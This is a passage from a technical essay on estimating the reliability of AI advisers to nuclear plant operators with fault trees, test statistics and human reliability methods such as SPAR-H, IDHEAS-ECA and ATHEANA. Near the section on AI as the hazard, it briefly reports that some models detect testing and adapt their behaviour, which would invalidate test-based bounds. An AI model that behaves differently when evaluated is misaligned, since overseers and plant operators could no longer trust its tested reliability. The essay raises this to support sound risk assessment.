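| misleading | advice to open the valve, worded so that the operator waits for the pump first | an error in using right advice |
| unneeded | a report of pump failure while cooling is normal | a possible new initiating event |

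Missing advice is fairly harmless if the operator notices. If *m* is the probability of missing advice, the probability of failure becomes (1 − m)F + mh′, where h′ is the error probability of an operator who expected advice and got none. This may be higher than *h*, because the operator may have lost time waiting for advice or be out of practice. But some advisers produce output only when they detect a problem, so operators may take silence to mean that all is well. Missing advice from such a system counts as wrong advice.

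An assessment can easily miss misleading advice. An expert who grades the adviser's text will mark it right, so it will not count towards *a*. It either lowers *r* or leads the operator to abandon a right judgement after right advice, a path to which the event tree assigns zero probability. Only tests with real operators can detect misleading advice.

Unneeded advice has a frequency per year rather than a probability per demand because it is given when no accident is under way. An operator who acts on it may commit an error of commission, such as shutting down healthy equipment.

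### A wrong diagnosis that recommends the right action

Suppose a steam generator tube has burst and the adviser diagnoses a broken coolant pipe. Both accidents require the operator to trip the reactor, so advice to trip is right even though the diagnosis is wrong. The operator must then isolate the damaged steam generator, but advice for a broken coolant pipe would leave it connected. The same misdiagnosis therefore produces right advice for one human failure event but not for the next.

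So *a* describes an adviser on a particular decision. Lee and colleagues used one reliability figure for both tasks, which probably understated the adviser's reliability on the trip decision. The two decisions are also linked, because an operator who has tripped the reactor for the wrong reason takes the wrong diagnosis into the next step. The analyst has to estimate the second failure probability for an operator who already holds that wrong diagnosis.

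A PSA estimates the probability that the plant does not get the action it requires, so a wrong diagnosis that happens to lead to the right action is not a failure. Counting every wrong diagnosis as a failure would be simpler and would avoid giving the adviser credit for luck, but it would include these cases. It would also miss cases where the diagnosis is right but the recommended action comes from an old procedure and no longer works.

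### The fault tree

The top event is that wrong advice reaches the operator. Bao and colleagues put three branches under each digital device: hardware faults, faults in its own software, and faults in its information sources. A hardware fault in an adviser usually leaves the screen blank, so it belongs in a separate tree for missing advice. The tree below uses invented numbers. It has two causes in the adviser's inputs, two in the model, and a check on the output, such as a program that compares the advice with the plant's procedures.

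```
Wrong advice reaches the operator
└─ AND
   ├─ Adviser produces wrong advice
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ sensor data are wrong                       0.002
   │     ├─ plant documents are out of date             0.003
   │     ├─ model errs in a familiar situation          0.01
   │     └─ AND
   │        ├─ situation is outside the training data   0.1
   │        └─ model errs in such a situation           0.4
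   └─ Check on the output misses the error              0.1
```

The figures for sensors and documents cover only faults that make the advice wrong. An unfamiliar situation is a condition rather than a failure, because the model may still give correct advice, so it needs its own AND gate. The four causes add up to 0.055, and a check that misses one error in ten reduces this to 0.0055.

That last step assumes that the check works equally well against every cause. Suppose its developers measured the 10% on ordinary model errors. If the check reads the same sensors and the same documents as the adviser, it will miss every error that comes from them, and it may miss half of the errors in unfamiliar situations. The probability of wrong advice is then 0.002 + 0.003 + 0.001 + 0.02 = 0.026, almost five times as high. For an operator with h = 0.02 and q = r = 0.5, the break-even limit on *a* is 0.02,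 so this correction turns a helpful adviser into a harmful one. (The operator may be reading the faulty sensors too, which is a separate problem of dependence.)

Some checks measure how far the current readings lie from the training data. Bao and colleagues mention the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the training data spread in each direction. If the system withholds its advice beyond a certain distance, operators who would have received wrong advice there receive none. With the numbers above, an operator who defers to the system in half of all disagreements would fail in 21% of unfamiliar situations with the advice and in 2% without it. The real gap is probably smaller, since operators also err more often in unfamiliar situations.

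### Which branches can have numbers

Bao and colleagues applied existing methods for digital equipment to three information systems that show an operator when to trip a reactor by hand. In their fault tree, the failure probability was about 0.0001 for the safety-grade system and 0.0005 for each of the other two, and the probability of the top event was 0.00092. This fits an OR gate, in which trouble in any one system counts as a failure. If the operator needed only one correct display, the probability would be below 0.0001, so changing the definition of failure changes the result more than ninefold. The inputs were assumptions from an earlier report, and Bao and colleagues present the exercise only as a demonstration.

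Their framework has two methods for estimating such inputs. When software has plenty of test data, analysts use ORCAS. They test the program's internal workings, classify the defects they find, link each class to a type of failure and extrapolate from the rate at which new defects appear. For software with little data, they use BAHAMAS, which traces failures to mistakes by the people who specified, wrote and reviewed the program, and uses human reliability analysis to estimate how likely those mistakes are.

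Both methods would suit the conventional parts of an advisory system, such as the data links, the display and a rule-based check, but not the model. Bao and colleagues concede that their framework cannot predict how, when or how often an AI system will fail. ORCAS examines source code, but a trained model's behaviour depends mainly on its training data, and a developer can change that behaviour without changing the code. BAHAMAS assesses how carefully people developed the software, but a carefully developed model can still fail when the plant changes.

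Reactors change as they age, and replacing fuel or losing a sensor can change the data suddenly. Bao and colleagues compare three ways to handle this. A frozen model is easy to review but will become outdated. Engineers can replace it at intervals with a retrained one, but the versions may contradict each other, and the operators then have to decide which to believe. A model that keeps learning in service would adapt in principle, but Bao and colleagues consider it extremely dangerous because nobody can specify in advance all the limits on what it may learn. Any value of *a* therefore applies to one version of the adviser at one stage of the plant's life.

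Khalid, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Automation Trustworthiness in Nuclear Power Plants*, propose a method they call probabilistic validation for cases with too few real observations. The analyst lists every source of uncertainty in an automated system, carries them through a simulation and measures the resulting uncertainty in the system's output or in the risk of the whole plant. The smaller the part of this uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, the more trustworthy they consider the system. A separate criterion decides whether the total uncertainty is acceptable.

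Their example is an AI system that monitors camera images for fire in a room full of cables. They simulated 200 fire scenarios, rendered 50 images of each in virtual reality and trained a neural network to sort images into fire and no fire. The network was about 98.5% accurate on validation images. When the system detects a fire, an operator has to interpret the signal and send someone to look, and that person either puts out the fire or calls the fire brigade.

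The model handles late advice well because the analyst doesn't have to set an arbitrary cutoff for what counts as late. The durations of the human tasks add up to the time at which somebody starts fighting the fire, and the fire simulation then determines whether the cables have already overheated. The damage from a delayed signal therefore depends on the fire.

The 98.5% is harder to use because it is accuracy per image and combines missed fires with false alarms, whereas the simulation needs the probability that the system detects a given fire. Images of one fire share the same smoke, lighting and camera angle, so a system that misses the fire in the first image may well miss it in the rest. If errors on successive images were independent, the chance of missing a fire three times in a row would be about 3 in a million. The 98.5% also comes from simulated images. Khalid and colleagues would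 prefer real ones, but found that suitable images can be hard to get. Their method can include the difference between simulated and real fires in its estimate of plant risk only if somebody first estimates how large that difference is.

| Branch | Possible source of a number | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| sensor data are wrong | instrument failure records | the operator may rely on the same sensors |
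| documents are out of date | audits against the actual plant | every modification changes the rate |
| model errs in a familiar situation | tests on simulated accidents | the number of tests required |
| situation is outside the training data | expert judgement | nobody has a full list of situations |
| model errs in such a situation | tests on deliberately unusual cases | the real cases may be unusual in other ways |
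| check misses the error | planting known errors | each cause needs its own figure |

### How many tests it takes

Suppose an adviser fails on each demand with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that it gets through *n* demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

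Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

| Upper bound to be shown | Demands needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 |
| 0.000001 | about 3 million |

A single failure in 3,000 demands raises the bound from 0.001 to about 0.0016. The test is also hard to pass. An adviser with a true failure probability of 0.001 has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 demands without an error, and one with a probability of 0.0001 still fails the test about a quarter of the time. Strictly speaking, any update to the adviser restarts the count unless the developers can show that the change does not affect its errors.

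The bound also requires the test demands to be representative of real ones, and real accidents are too rare to provide a sample. In the small plant, normal cooling and the pump fail together 0.002 times a year, so the operator needs advice once every 500 years. Collecting 3,000 such demands would take 1.5 million years of operation. The demands therefore have to come from a simulator, which runs only accidents that somebody thought of. The adviser's developers probably thought of the same ones when they assembled the training data, so the tests are likely to overstate the adviser's reliability.

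Simulated demands may not be independent either. An engineer can produce 3,000 runs by varying the size and timing of 20 types of accident. If the adviser is either right on every run of a type or wrong on every run, the runs amount to 20 independent demands, and a perfect score supports an upper bound of only about 0.14 on the probability of wrong advice.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Developers usually report average accuracy across all test questions. Suppose 99% of an adviser's work is routine, with an error rate of 0.5%, and the other 1% concerns accidents, with an error rate of 30%. Its average accuracy is 99.2%, but the PSA should use the accident error rate, *a* = 0.3. Further training on routine questions could raise the average without changing *a*.

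In a recent test of reactor knowledge, averages concealed such differences. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, tested the open model Gemma 4 on 697 usable questions from 14 past papers of the multiple-choice fundamentals examination that US operators had to pass. The pass mark was 80%. The version they tested was small enough for a plant to run on one workstation with no outside connection. Much stronger models are available, so the scores do not show the limit of current AI.

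The model as supplied answered 52% of the questions correctly and passed none of the examination papers. The best of the eight configurations scored 79.8% and passed eight papers. Hwang and colleagues had trained that version further on old examination questions with worked explanations, and a search program supplied it with passages from engineering handbooks. Accuracy rose from 47% to 83% on questions without a figure but fell from 71% to 68% on the 136 questions with a diagram or graph. The 28-point rise in average accuracy would not have helped an operator with a question about a piping diagram.

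Results on one test paper, from 2015, may show the effect of gaps in the training data. The original model scored 4 points below its average for that reactor type, while the improved model scored 11 points below its own. Hwang and colleagues infer that the extra training covered the paper's topics poorly, and they warn that an assistant with such a gap will not sound less confident. The inference is plausible but weak, because a score on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 11 points.

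The examination is also a poor substitute for accident demands. It has no questions on emergency procedures or on a particular plant, and a right answer earns full marks even if the reasoning is faulty. The 20% error rate is evidence about engineering knowledge and cannot be used as *a* for any decision in a control room.

Stronger models make fewer errors on easy questions, but they do not always repeat their successes. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 tasks that most people find simple, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The tasks came in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

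Much of that fall is arithmetic, since four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time are all right in only 89% of cases. For one advised decision, the relevant error rate is still 2% to 4%. The lower score is a better guide for an accident in which the operator needs several right answers in succession. Engineers need to test a program only once on each demand if it always gives the same answer to the same input. They need to test a model whose answers vary repeatedly, because it may pass a demand in the simulator and fail the identical one in the plant.

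These percentages are not estimates of *a* either. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries, so the set is harder for models than a random sample of easy questions. The types of error may be more useful to a designer. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with it than with text. A designer can avoid that weakness by giving the adviser plant readings as numbers instead of diagrams or camera images.

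### One in a million

Bye compares an AI's 94% of correct answers with a failure rate of one in a million but gives no unit for that rate, and the comparison depends on the unit. If he means one failure in a million demands, a test would need 3 million demands without a failure. If he means failures per hour, even the 94% adviser could meet the standard in the small plant. The operator needs it 0.002 times a year, so it would give wrong advice in an accident 0.00012 times a year, or about once in 73 million hours. This rate is low only because accidents are rare, and it does not measure whether the advice helps when one occurs.

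Plants achieve very low failure rates by combining several less reliable layers, and Bye proposes the same approach for AI. He describes a machine-learning program that controlled the level of a tank in a chemical plant where a conventional controller could not do the job. Engineers can limit such a program's inputs and outputs and then test it for that one use. If it fails, a conventional safety system shuts the process down, so the safety claim can rest on that system instead of the AI. If the program is wrong 6% of the time and the shutdown system fails once in 10,000 demands, an accident would occur in 6 of every million uses, provided that the two fail independently.

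Designers can confine an adviser in a similar way, for example by letting it choose only from a list of approved procedures. This rules out invented instructions, but the adviser can still choose the wrong procedure. Conventional backups protect well against bad advice in normal running, as long as they are working and the operator does not switch them off on the adviser's recommendation. But advice matters most in a PSA when no backup remains to correct the operator's mistakes. In the small plant, the operator needs advice only after both the normal cooling and the automatic pump have failed. In the tube rupture that Lee and colleagues modelled, the automatic trip had also failed.

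### AI as the source of the hazard

PSA is also used in AI safety to analyse the AI system itself as the hazard. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from what a general-purpose system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, and traces paths from there to harm to society. In the analysis of an advised decision, the accident instead starts with an event such as a broken pipe, and the AI can affect it only through the operator.

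Wisakanto and colleagues argue that fault trees suit modern AI poorly. Engineers can calculate the reliability of a power grid from its generators and transformers, but they cannot divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. A capable system may also fail in ways that nobody put in the diagram. The tree for wrong advice avoids the first difficulty by treating the network's failure as a single basic event, but the analyst must then estimate its probability from tests or judgement.

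For risks without a track record, Wisakanto and colleagues estimate likelihood in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of single values. An analyst could do the same for the branch for unfamiliar situations. If the model's error probability there is between 0.1 and 1, the probability that wrong advice reaches the operator in the invented example is between 0.011 and 0.056. The break-even limit of 0.02 is within that range, so the analyst cannot yet tell whether the adviser would help.

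They also point out that some models can detect when they are being tested and adapt their behavior. If an adviser behaved differently in a simulator than in a real accident, its test demands would not be representative, and the 3/n bound would not apply no matter how many it passed.

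## Human error probabilities when advice is available

A fault tree for wrong advice covers events up to the point where the advice appears on the operator's screen. Human reliability analysis (HRA) covers how the operator responds, but none of its standard methods has a factor for AI advice. Analysts have to represent the advice through factors meant for gauges, procedures and training, and the estimated error probability depends on which factors they choose.

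### Failures that involve the adviser

A PSA names a human failure event after the needed action that was not carried out, as in "operators fail to isolate the damaged steam generator". AI advice adds new ways for such an event to happen. The online note *Human Reliability Analysis* lists three: following incorrect advice, overriding correct advice, and failing to notice that the AI has made something up. The third is a reason for following incorrect advice, not a separate way to fail, and the list omits cases where the AI gives no advice. This section therefore uses these three categories: following wrong advice, rejecting right advice, and failing to act because the AI gave no warning.

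To distinguish these errors from an ordinary diagnosis error, the analyst has to ask what the same operator would have done without the adviser. Suppose a reactor is losing coolant through a leaking steam generator tube. The operator has to recognise the tube leak and isolate that steam generator, but the symptoms resemble those of a leaking pipe.

| Failure | What happens | Same operator without the adviser | Probability |
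|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary diagnosis error | the operator blames a pipe | fails | h |
| following wrong advice | the AI blames a pipe, and the operator drops a right diagnosis | succeeds | (1 − h)a(1 − q) |
| rejecting right advice | the AI names the tube, but the operator still blames a pipe | fails | h(1 − a)(1 − r) |
| failing to act because of silence | the AI raises no alert, and the operator stops watching the gauges | succeeds | (1 − h)a(1 − q) |

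In the last row, *a* is the probability that the AI stays silent, and *q* is the probability that an operator who would have noticed the leak without the AI still notices it.

An operator who rejects correct advice has already made an ordinary diagnosis error. The rejection leaves that error uncorrected but adds no new risk. An analyst who keeps the old basic event for diagnosis errors and adds a new one for rejected advice therefore counts the same error twice. With h = 0.02, a = 0.01 and q = r = 0.5, the correct failure probability is 0.015, but adding the first three rows of the table gives 0.035.

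Following wrong advice adds risk and can produce an error of commission, such as isolating a healthy steam generator. Failures caused by the AI giving no advice are harder to find afterwards because the log contains no recommendation, so an investigator may attribute them to ordinary lapses of attention.

### The leak in SPAR-H

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis) is a quick method that Gertman and colleagues published in 2005. It gives every diagnosis a nominal error probability of 0.01 and every action one of 0.001. The analyst then rates eight performance-shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, training, procedures, interface, fitness for duty and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier, and the error probability is

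P = nominal probability × m₁ × m₂ × … × m₈

Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, identify three factors that could partly account for AI. The interface factor already covers the quality of software. Complexity could reflect how much the AI simplifies or complicates the task, and training could reflect how well operators know the system. Some other methods also have a teamwork factor, which would suit an AI that people treat as a colleague, though at the time they thought this sounded like science fiction. They warn that nobody set the existing values with AI in mind.

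The multipliers below are SPAR-H's own values for a diagnosis. Applying them to an AI adviser is illustrative.

| Factor | Favourable rating | Unfavourable rating |
|---|---|---|
| interface | good: 0.5 | missing or misleading: 50 |
| complexity | obvious diagnosis: 0.1 | highly complex: 5 |
| training | high: 0.5 | low: 10 |

An analyst who rates the adviser as a good interface gets an error probability of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 for the leak. One who also decides that the adviser makes the diagnosis obvious, and that operators have trained well with it, gets 0.00025. That is one fortieth of the initial 0.01, and the analyst has attributed the whole reduction to one device.

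Unfavourable ratings can push the product above 1. The three in the table multiply to 2,500, which would make the error probability 25. When at least three factors are unfavourable, SPAR-H therefore uses a corrected formula, in which N is the nominal probability and M the product of the multipliers:

P = N × M / (N × (M − 1) + 1)

This gives 0.96.

The larger difficulty is that SPAR-H uses one rating per factor for the whole situation, but the same adviser is a good interface when it is right and a misleading one when it is wrong. The analyst can run the method once for each case, which gives a failure probability of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 after right advice and 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 after wrong advice. If the advice is wrong in 5% of leaks, the overall failure probability is 0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.030, three times the 0.01 for an operator with no adviser. A single rating of "good" would have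 given 0.005, half the probability with no adviser.

These two results also show that using the multipliers amounts to assuming an operator with *r* = 0.5 and a *q* of just over 0.5, almost exactly the values that Lee and colleagues assumed for skilled reactor operators. The agreement is a coincidence and is not evidence for either set of numbers. The multiplier of 50 may be too high for advice, because it describes misleading instruments, and an operator can check an adviser against the instruments.

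### The leak in IDHEAS-ECA

A newer method comes from the US regulator. NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, which appeared in October 2022 as NUREG-2256, divides a task into five mental functions:

- detection, which means noticing cues and gathering information;
- understanding, which means making sense of the situation;
- decisionmaking, which includes choosing a strategy and planning;
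- action execution;
- interteam coordination, which means the joint work of separate teams.

A task fails if any function that it needs fails, or if time runs out. The combination rule is

P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

Here Pc is the probability of a mental or manual failure when there is enough time, and Pt is the probability that the task takes longer than the time available. The same rule gives Pc from the failure probabilities of the functions the task needs. If a task needs detection, understanding and execution, for example, Pc is 1 minus the product of their three probabilities of success.

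The base probability for each function depends on how familiar the scenario is, how available and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. Seventeen other factors have weights that increase this probability. Weights of 5 and 10 together raise it by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) + (10 − 1) = 14, whereas multiplying them, as SPAR-H does, would give 50. The NRC funded PNNL, a US national laboratory, to evaluate the technical basis for applying the factors this way.

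The case without an adviser assumes that operators have trained for the leak but rarely face it. The tables then give 0.001 for detection, 0.01 for understanding and 0.001 for execution. Decisionmaking does not apply if the procedure dictates the response to each diagnosis, and a single control room crew needs no interteam coordination. Pc is therefore 1 − 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.999 = 0.012, and most of it comes from errors in understanding.

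Correct advice is awkward to enter because the factors can only worsen performance or leave it unchanged. The NRC lets analysts credit a helpful condition by removing a difficulty. For example, if the adviser makes an unfamiliar leak as easy to diagnose as a routine one, the probability of misunderstanding drops from 0.01 to 0.001. It cannot drop further this way because 0.001 is the method's minimum for that function, based on the assumption that a crew with peer checking and supervision can do no better.

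The analyst can also divide the error probability by a recovery factor, which represents the chance that the crew catches its own error. A factor of 2 corresponds to an adviser that is never wrong and has r = 0.5. NRC gives no standard values and asks for a specific mechanism, enough time and a crew member whose job is to notice the cue. It also warns that the base probabilities already include checking by colleagues. The recovery factor cannot be less than 1, so it cannot represent an adviser that makes operators more likely to err.

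For wrong advice, the tables offer several entries that could apply, and each gives a different probability of misunderstanding the leak:

| Entry in the tables | Value | Failure of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| conflicts in key information | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| conflicting information, cues or symptoms | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| key information is misleading | 0.3 | 0.31 |

The first two suit an operator who sees that the advice disagrees with the gauges, and the third suits one who does not. An analyst who cannot tell which operator to expect is left with a fivefold range of results for the same wrong advice. Another entry, with a weight of 2, covers systems whose behaviour people cannot easily predict. It describes many AI models well and would double any of these results.

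Other weights concern the operator's habits. A weight of 30 applies when the procedure does not tell operators to seek confirmation of data that may mislead them. Multiplying it by the 0.3 for misleading information would give about 9, which is not a valid probability, so the method's rule against counting the same difficulty twice is essential here. NRC bases most of the weights on collected data about human error, but uses 1.1 as a placeholder where studies show a harmful effect without measuring its size. All six weights for poor staffing are 1.1.

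SPAR-H and IDHEAS-ECA can now be compared on the diagnosis alone:

| | SPAR-H | IDHEAS-ECA |
|---|---|---|
| failure without an adviser | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| failure after right advice | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| failure after wrong advice | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| implied *q* and *r* | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.7 and 0.9 |
| adviser helps if *a* is below | 0.010 | 0.029 |

If the advice is wrong in 2% of leaks, the adviser does harm according to SPAR-H and helps according to IDHEAS-ECA. The two methods give different results only because of values that their developers chose for other purposes. In the experiments that Berger and colleagues pooled, people accepted correct advice in only 34% of the cases where it differed from their own judgment, so an *r* of 0.9 looks high, although those people were not reactor operators.

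### Where an adviser does not fit

IDHEAS-ECA's fifth function, interteam coordination, covers work between separate groups, such as the control room crew and workers in the field. The other four functions already include cooperation within a crew, so an AI adviser on the control room screen affects detection, understanding and decisionmaking. *HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations*, an online comparison, recommends extending the method's "teamwork" function to cover people who work with AI, but the method has no such function.

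The mistake seems easy to make. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) asked the language model Claude Opus 4.1 to apply IDHEAS-ECA to a steam generator tube rupture, and the model also called the fifth function "Teamwork". Two of the method's developers, Xing and Chang, reviewed the result and corrected the term. They added that a tube rupture typically needs no interteam coordination. The fifth function would be a better fit for an AI that advises a remote support centre, which then instructs the control room.

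### The time that advice takes

Advice also affects Pt, because operators spend time reading and checking it. As an invented example, suppose the crew has exactly 20 minutes to deal with the leak and half of all crews would finish within 10. NRC recommends modeling the time required with a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow crews. One of NRC's options for setting the spread uses data on control room actions. With that spread, 0.7% of crews would run out of time.

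| | Median time | Pc | Pt | Total failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no adviser | 10 minutes | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.019 |
| adviser that is always right and saves 2 minutes | 8 minutes | 0.003 | 0.0005 | 0.004 |
| adviser that is always right and costs 2 minutes | 12 minutes | 0.003 | 0.034 | 0.037 |

An adviser that is never wrong can thus double the failure probability if checking its advice takes two minutes. A crew that is short of time might skip the checks, but this would lower *q* and expose the crew to wrong advice. The analyst has to assume the same amount of checking in Pc and Pt, so crediting operators with careful checking in Pc means including the time for it in Pt.

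### Situations that make a wrong action look right

SPAR-H and IDHEAS-ECA start from an action that the operators should take. ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis), another NRC method, starts from a harmful action. The analyst then searches for situations in which that action would seem sensible, called error-forcing contexts. The classic case is the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, in which operators cut back the emergency cooling because a misleading water level made them think the reactor had too much water.

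The probability of the failure is a sum over these contexts:

P = Σ p(context) × p(unsafe act given context)

For the leak, the unsafe act is to leave the damaged steam generator connected. The analyst looks for conditions in which the AI would wrongly diagnose a pipe leak and the operator would have little reason to doubt it. One such condition is a failed radiation monitor on the steam line, because both the AI and an operator checking its advice would lack the reading that best distinguishes a tube leak from a pipe leak.

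An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that the monitor has failed in 2% of leaks. In those leaks the advice is wrong half the time, and only 30% of operators with a right diagnosis keep to it after wrong advice. In all other leaks the advice is wrong 1% of the time, and 90% of such operators resist it. Leaving aside operators who would have been wrong anyway, the probability that the adviser misleads the operator is

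0.02 × 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.98 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.008

An analyst who first averaged *a* and *q* over all leaks would get 0.0198 and 0.888, and would then calculate a probability of only 0.0022. This is too low because the advice is worst when operators are least able to reject it. Nearly nine-tenths of the cases in which operators are misled occur in the 2% of leaks with a failed monitor, so a rule to withhold advice when the monitor fails would remove most of the harm.

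ATHEANA's weakness is that its probabilities come from panels of experts. *HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations* suggests using ATHEANA to find the dangerous scenarios, IDHEAS-ECA to analyse how people fail in them, and SPAR-H to calculate the probabilities. The first two steps make sense, but IDHEAS-ECA already produces a probability, and using SPAR-H's coarse multipliers instead would lose detail from the analysis.

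### Flight 302 as a crew response tree

The Phoenix method represents the crew's task as a separate tree, called the crew response tree. It follows the interactions between crew and system and branches wherever the crew can leave the successful path. Fault trees below each branch connect the failure to crew failure modes, which are standard types of error in gathering information, deciding or acting. The original list has 19 modes. Bayesian networks link the modes to causes such as stress and poor training.

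*Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents* (Jafarli and Al-Douri, 2026) applies Phoenix to Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed on 10 March 2019. A sensor on each side of the aircraft measured the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. The left one failed shortly after take-off and read 74.5 degrees, while the right one never exceeded 15.3. MCAS, a program that pushed the nose down when this angle was too high, was relying on the faulty sensor.

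The crew response tree takes its five branches from the checklist for a runaway stabilizer, the tail surface that MCAS moved:

| What the crew had to do | What happened |
|---|---|
| hold the control column | the crew did so |
| disengage the autopilot | the crew did not, and it later disconnected by itself |
| disengage the autothrottle, which controls engine power | the crew left it on, and the aircraft flew too fast |
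| cut electric power to the stabilizer | the crew did so, but only after MCAS had acted twice |
| turn the stabilizer by hand | the force of the air made the wheel too heavy to turn |

The crew then restored electric power to move the stabilizer. This let MCAS push the nose down again, and the aircraft went into its final dive.

The fault trees contain eight human failure events, which arise from 13 occurrences of seven failure modes. Nine occurrences are failures to act correctly, three are failures of decision and one is a failure to gather information. The analysts start from a base probability and raise it for bad conditions. For holding the column, the base probability of an incorrect operation is 0.00029, and high stress and poor attention raise it to 0.0008.

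Jafarli and Al-Douri calculate the highest failure probability for turning the stabilizer by hand and the lowest for the two steps that the crew completed. They regard the low values as reasonable because the crew succeeded. This is a weak test, since Jafarli and Al-Douri knew how each step had ended when they chose the conditions. In a PSA, analysts have to assign the probabilities in advance. Skogstad and colleagues point out that including AI in a retrospective analysis is much easier because the analyst already knows how every system behaved.

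The paper presents the crash as a conflict between people and automated systems, but MCAS moved the stabilizer itself instead of advising the pilots. This changes the analysis in three ways. First, its failure belongs in the tree as an equipment failure and can be dangerous without any human mistake. Second, bad automation endangers a crew that does nothing, whereas bad advice does not, provided that the aircraft is otherwise flying normally. Third, each movement of the stabilizer changed the task that followed, whereas a recommendation leaves the aircraft as it was. The probabilities for Flight 302 cannot be used to estimate *q*, because the pilots never had a recommendation to accept or refuse.

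The closest thing to advice on the flight was the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The warning was false because the faulty sensor had set it off, but the procedure for responding to it included turning off the autothrottle, which would have kept the speed down. Jafarli and Al-Douri count the lack of response as a failure. This is the right choice for a PSA because the response would have been useful even though the diagnosis was wrong.

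### The case for new methods

Skogstad and colleagues doubt that traditional HRA can handle AI, for three reasons. AI is difficult to fit into existing factors, analysts are unlikely to understand the whole system, and a system that learns in service would soon make their analysis out of date.

AI changes the task itself. Operators who once made decisions begin to supervise, and as they rely more on the AI, they may stop taking part in decisions while still nominally in charge. A method that assigns one probability to a fixed task is poorly suited to such a gradual change. Workload can also increase. Chesley Sullenberger, the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River, described how a late runway change now requires resetting several systems, although a skilled pilot could work out the approach faster without them.

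The remaining reason is that AI may indirectly affect errors in tasks where nobody uses it, by changing training needs, the number of staff or the standing of a profession. Skogstad and colleagues would ideally create new task types and factors for AI. They also suggest dynamic HRA, which simulates the crew and the plant together as an accident unfolds.

Bye takes the opposite view, though not as a direct reply. Automation may create new failure modes, but AI may add no others, because the person's role towards the technology matters, not how engineers built it. Most modern HRA methods start from the human, so they should still work.

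The leak supports Bye on the types of failure, because an operator whom an AI misleads has failed to understand the situation, and IDHEAS-ECA already has that category. The objection about systems that learn is also weaker in a control room, where the plant can insist on a frozen model, an option that Bao and colleagues discuss. But a PSA also needs probabilities, and Skogstad and colleagues have the stronger case on those. Two existing methods produced opposite results for the same adviser, and neither had a value based on AI advice. Their point about changing roles also still holds, because people's habits can change even when the model they use is frozen.

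Analysts therefore do not need a whole new method. They could keep the existing failure categories, calculate each task once for right advice and once for wrong advice, and replace the borrowed values with measured ones. However, *HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations* found no empirical data on AI in nuclear operations as of April 2026, and Jafarli and Al-Douri left defining AI failure modes to future work. Simulator trials could supply the data, but researchers would have to plant wrong advice, because an adviser that is wrong 2% of the time would give only about two trials in every hundred for estimating *q*.

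## Dependence between the person and the AI

If a person misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 30%, together they will miss only 6%, provided that their misses are independent. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) uses this calculation to argue that an imperfect AI can still make a laboratory much safer. By the same calculation, a tired person on a night shift who misses half of all hazards would miss 15% with the AI's help.

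The paper responds to the developers of LabSafety Bench, a test of how well AI models recognise laboratory hazards. They called models unsafe to deploy because none scored above 70% at identifying hazards. Radpour objects that this treats the AI as the only safeguard, whereas safety engineers ask how much a new safeguard adds to the existing ones. People get tired, overlook things while they concentrate on a task, and come to accept small deviations as normal. An AI has none of these weaknesses, so it should make mistakes on different hazards than people do. It can therefore work as a parallel check on the person, and Radpour considers a needless warning a minor drawback compared with the benefit of catching a hazard that the person missed.

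A person who misses 20% of hazards and an AI that misses 30% will together miss 6% only if the AI misses 30% of the hazards that the person misses. With the same individual miss rates, they would together miss none if the AI found everything the person overlooked, and 20%, as many as the person alone, if the AI overlooked all of the same hazards.

Radpour calls uncorrelated errors the main determinant of risk reduction, and warns that errors become correlated when people defer to wrong output. But the paper only assumes that an adviser's errors stay largely uncorrelated with lapses of human attention. It cites clinical research in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. If the errors were independent, an AI that missed 55% of cases would produce that result (0.22 × 0.55 ≈ 0.12). A much more accurate AI could also produce it if its errors overlapped with the doctors' or if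 the doctors often ignored its advice.

### Redundancy that the person has to use

The multiplication also assumes that the person acts on everything the AI finds, and never drops a hazard because the AI is silent about it. In the notation of the event tree, this means r = 1 and q = 1. Let *J* be the probability that the person's own judgement and the advice are both wrong. The formula for the probability of failure with advice then becomes

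F = h(1 − r) + a(1 − q) + J(q + r − 1)

If the errors are independent, J = ha, the same formula as before. The table applies it to the laboratory, with h = 0.2 and a = 0.3.

| q | r | F if errors are independent (J = 0.06) | F if the AI misses everything the person misses (J = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
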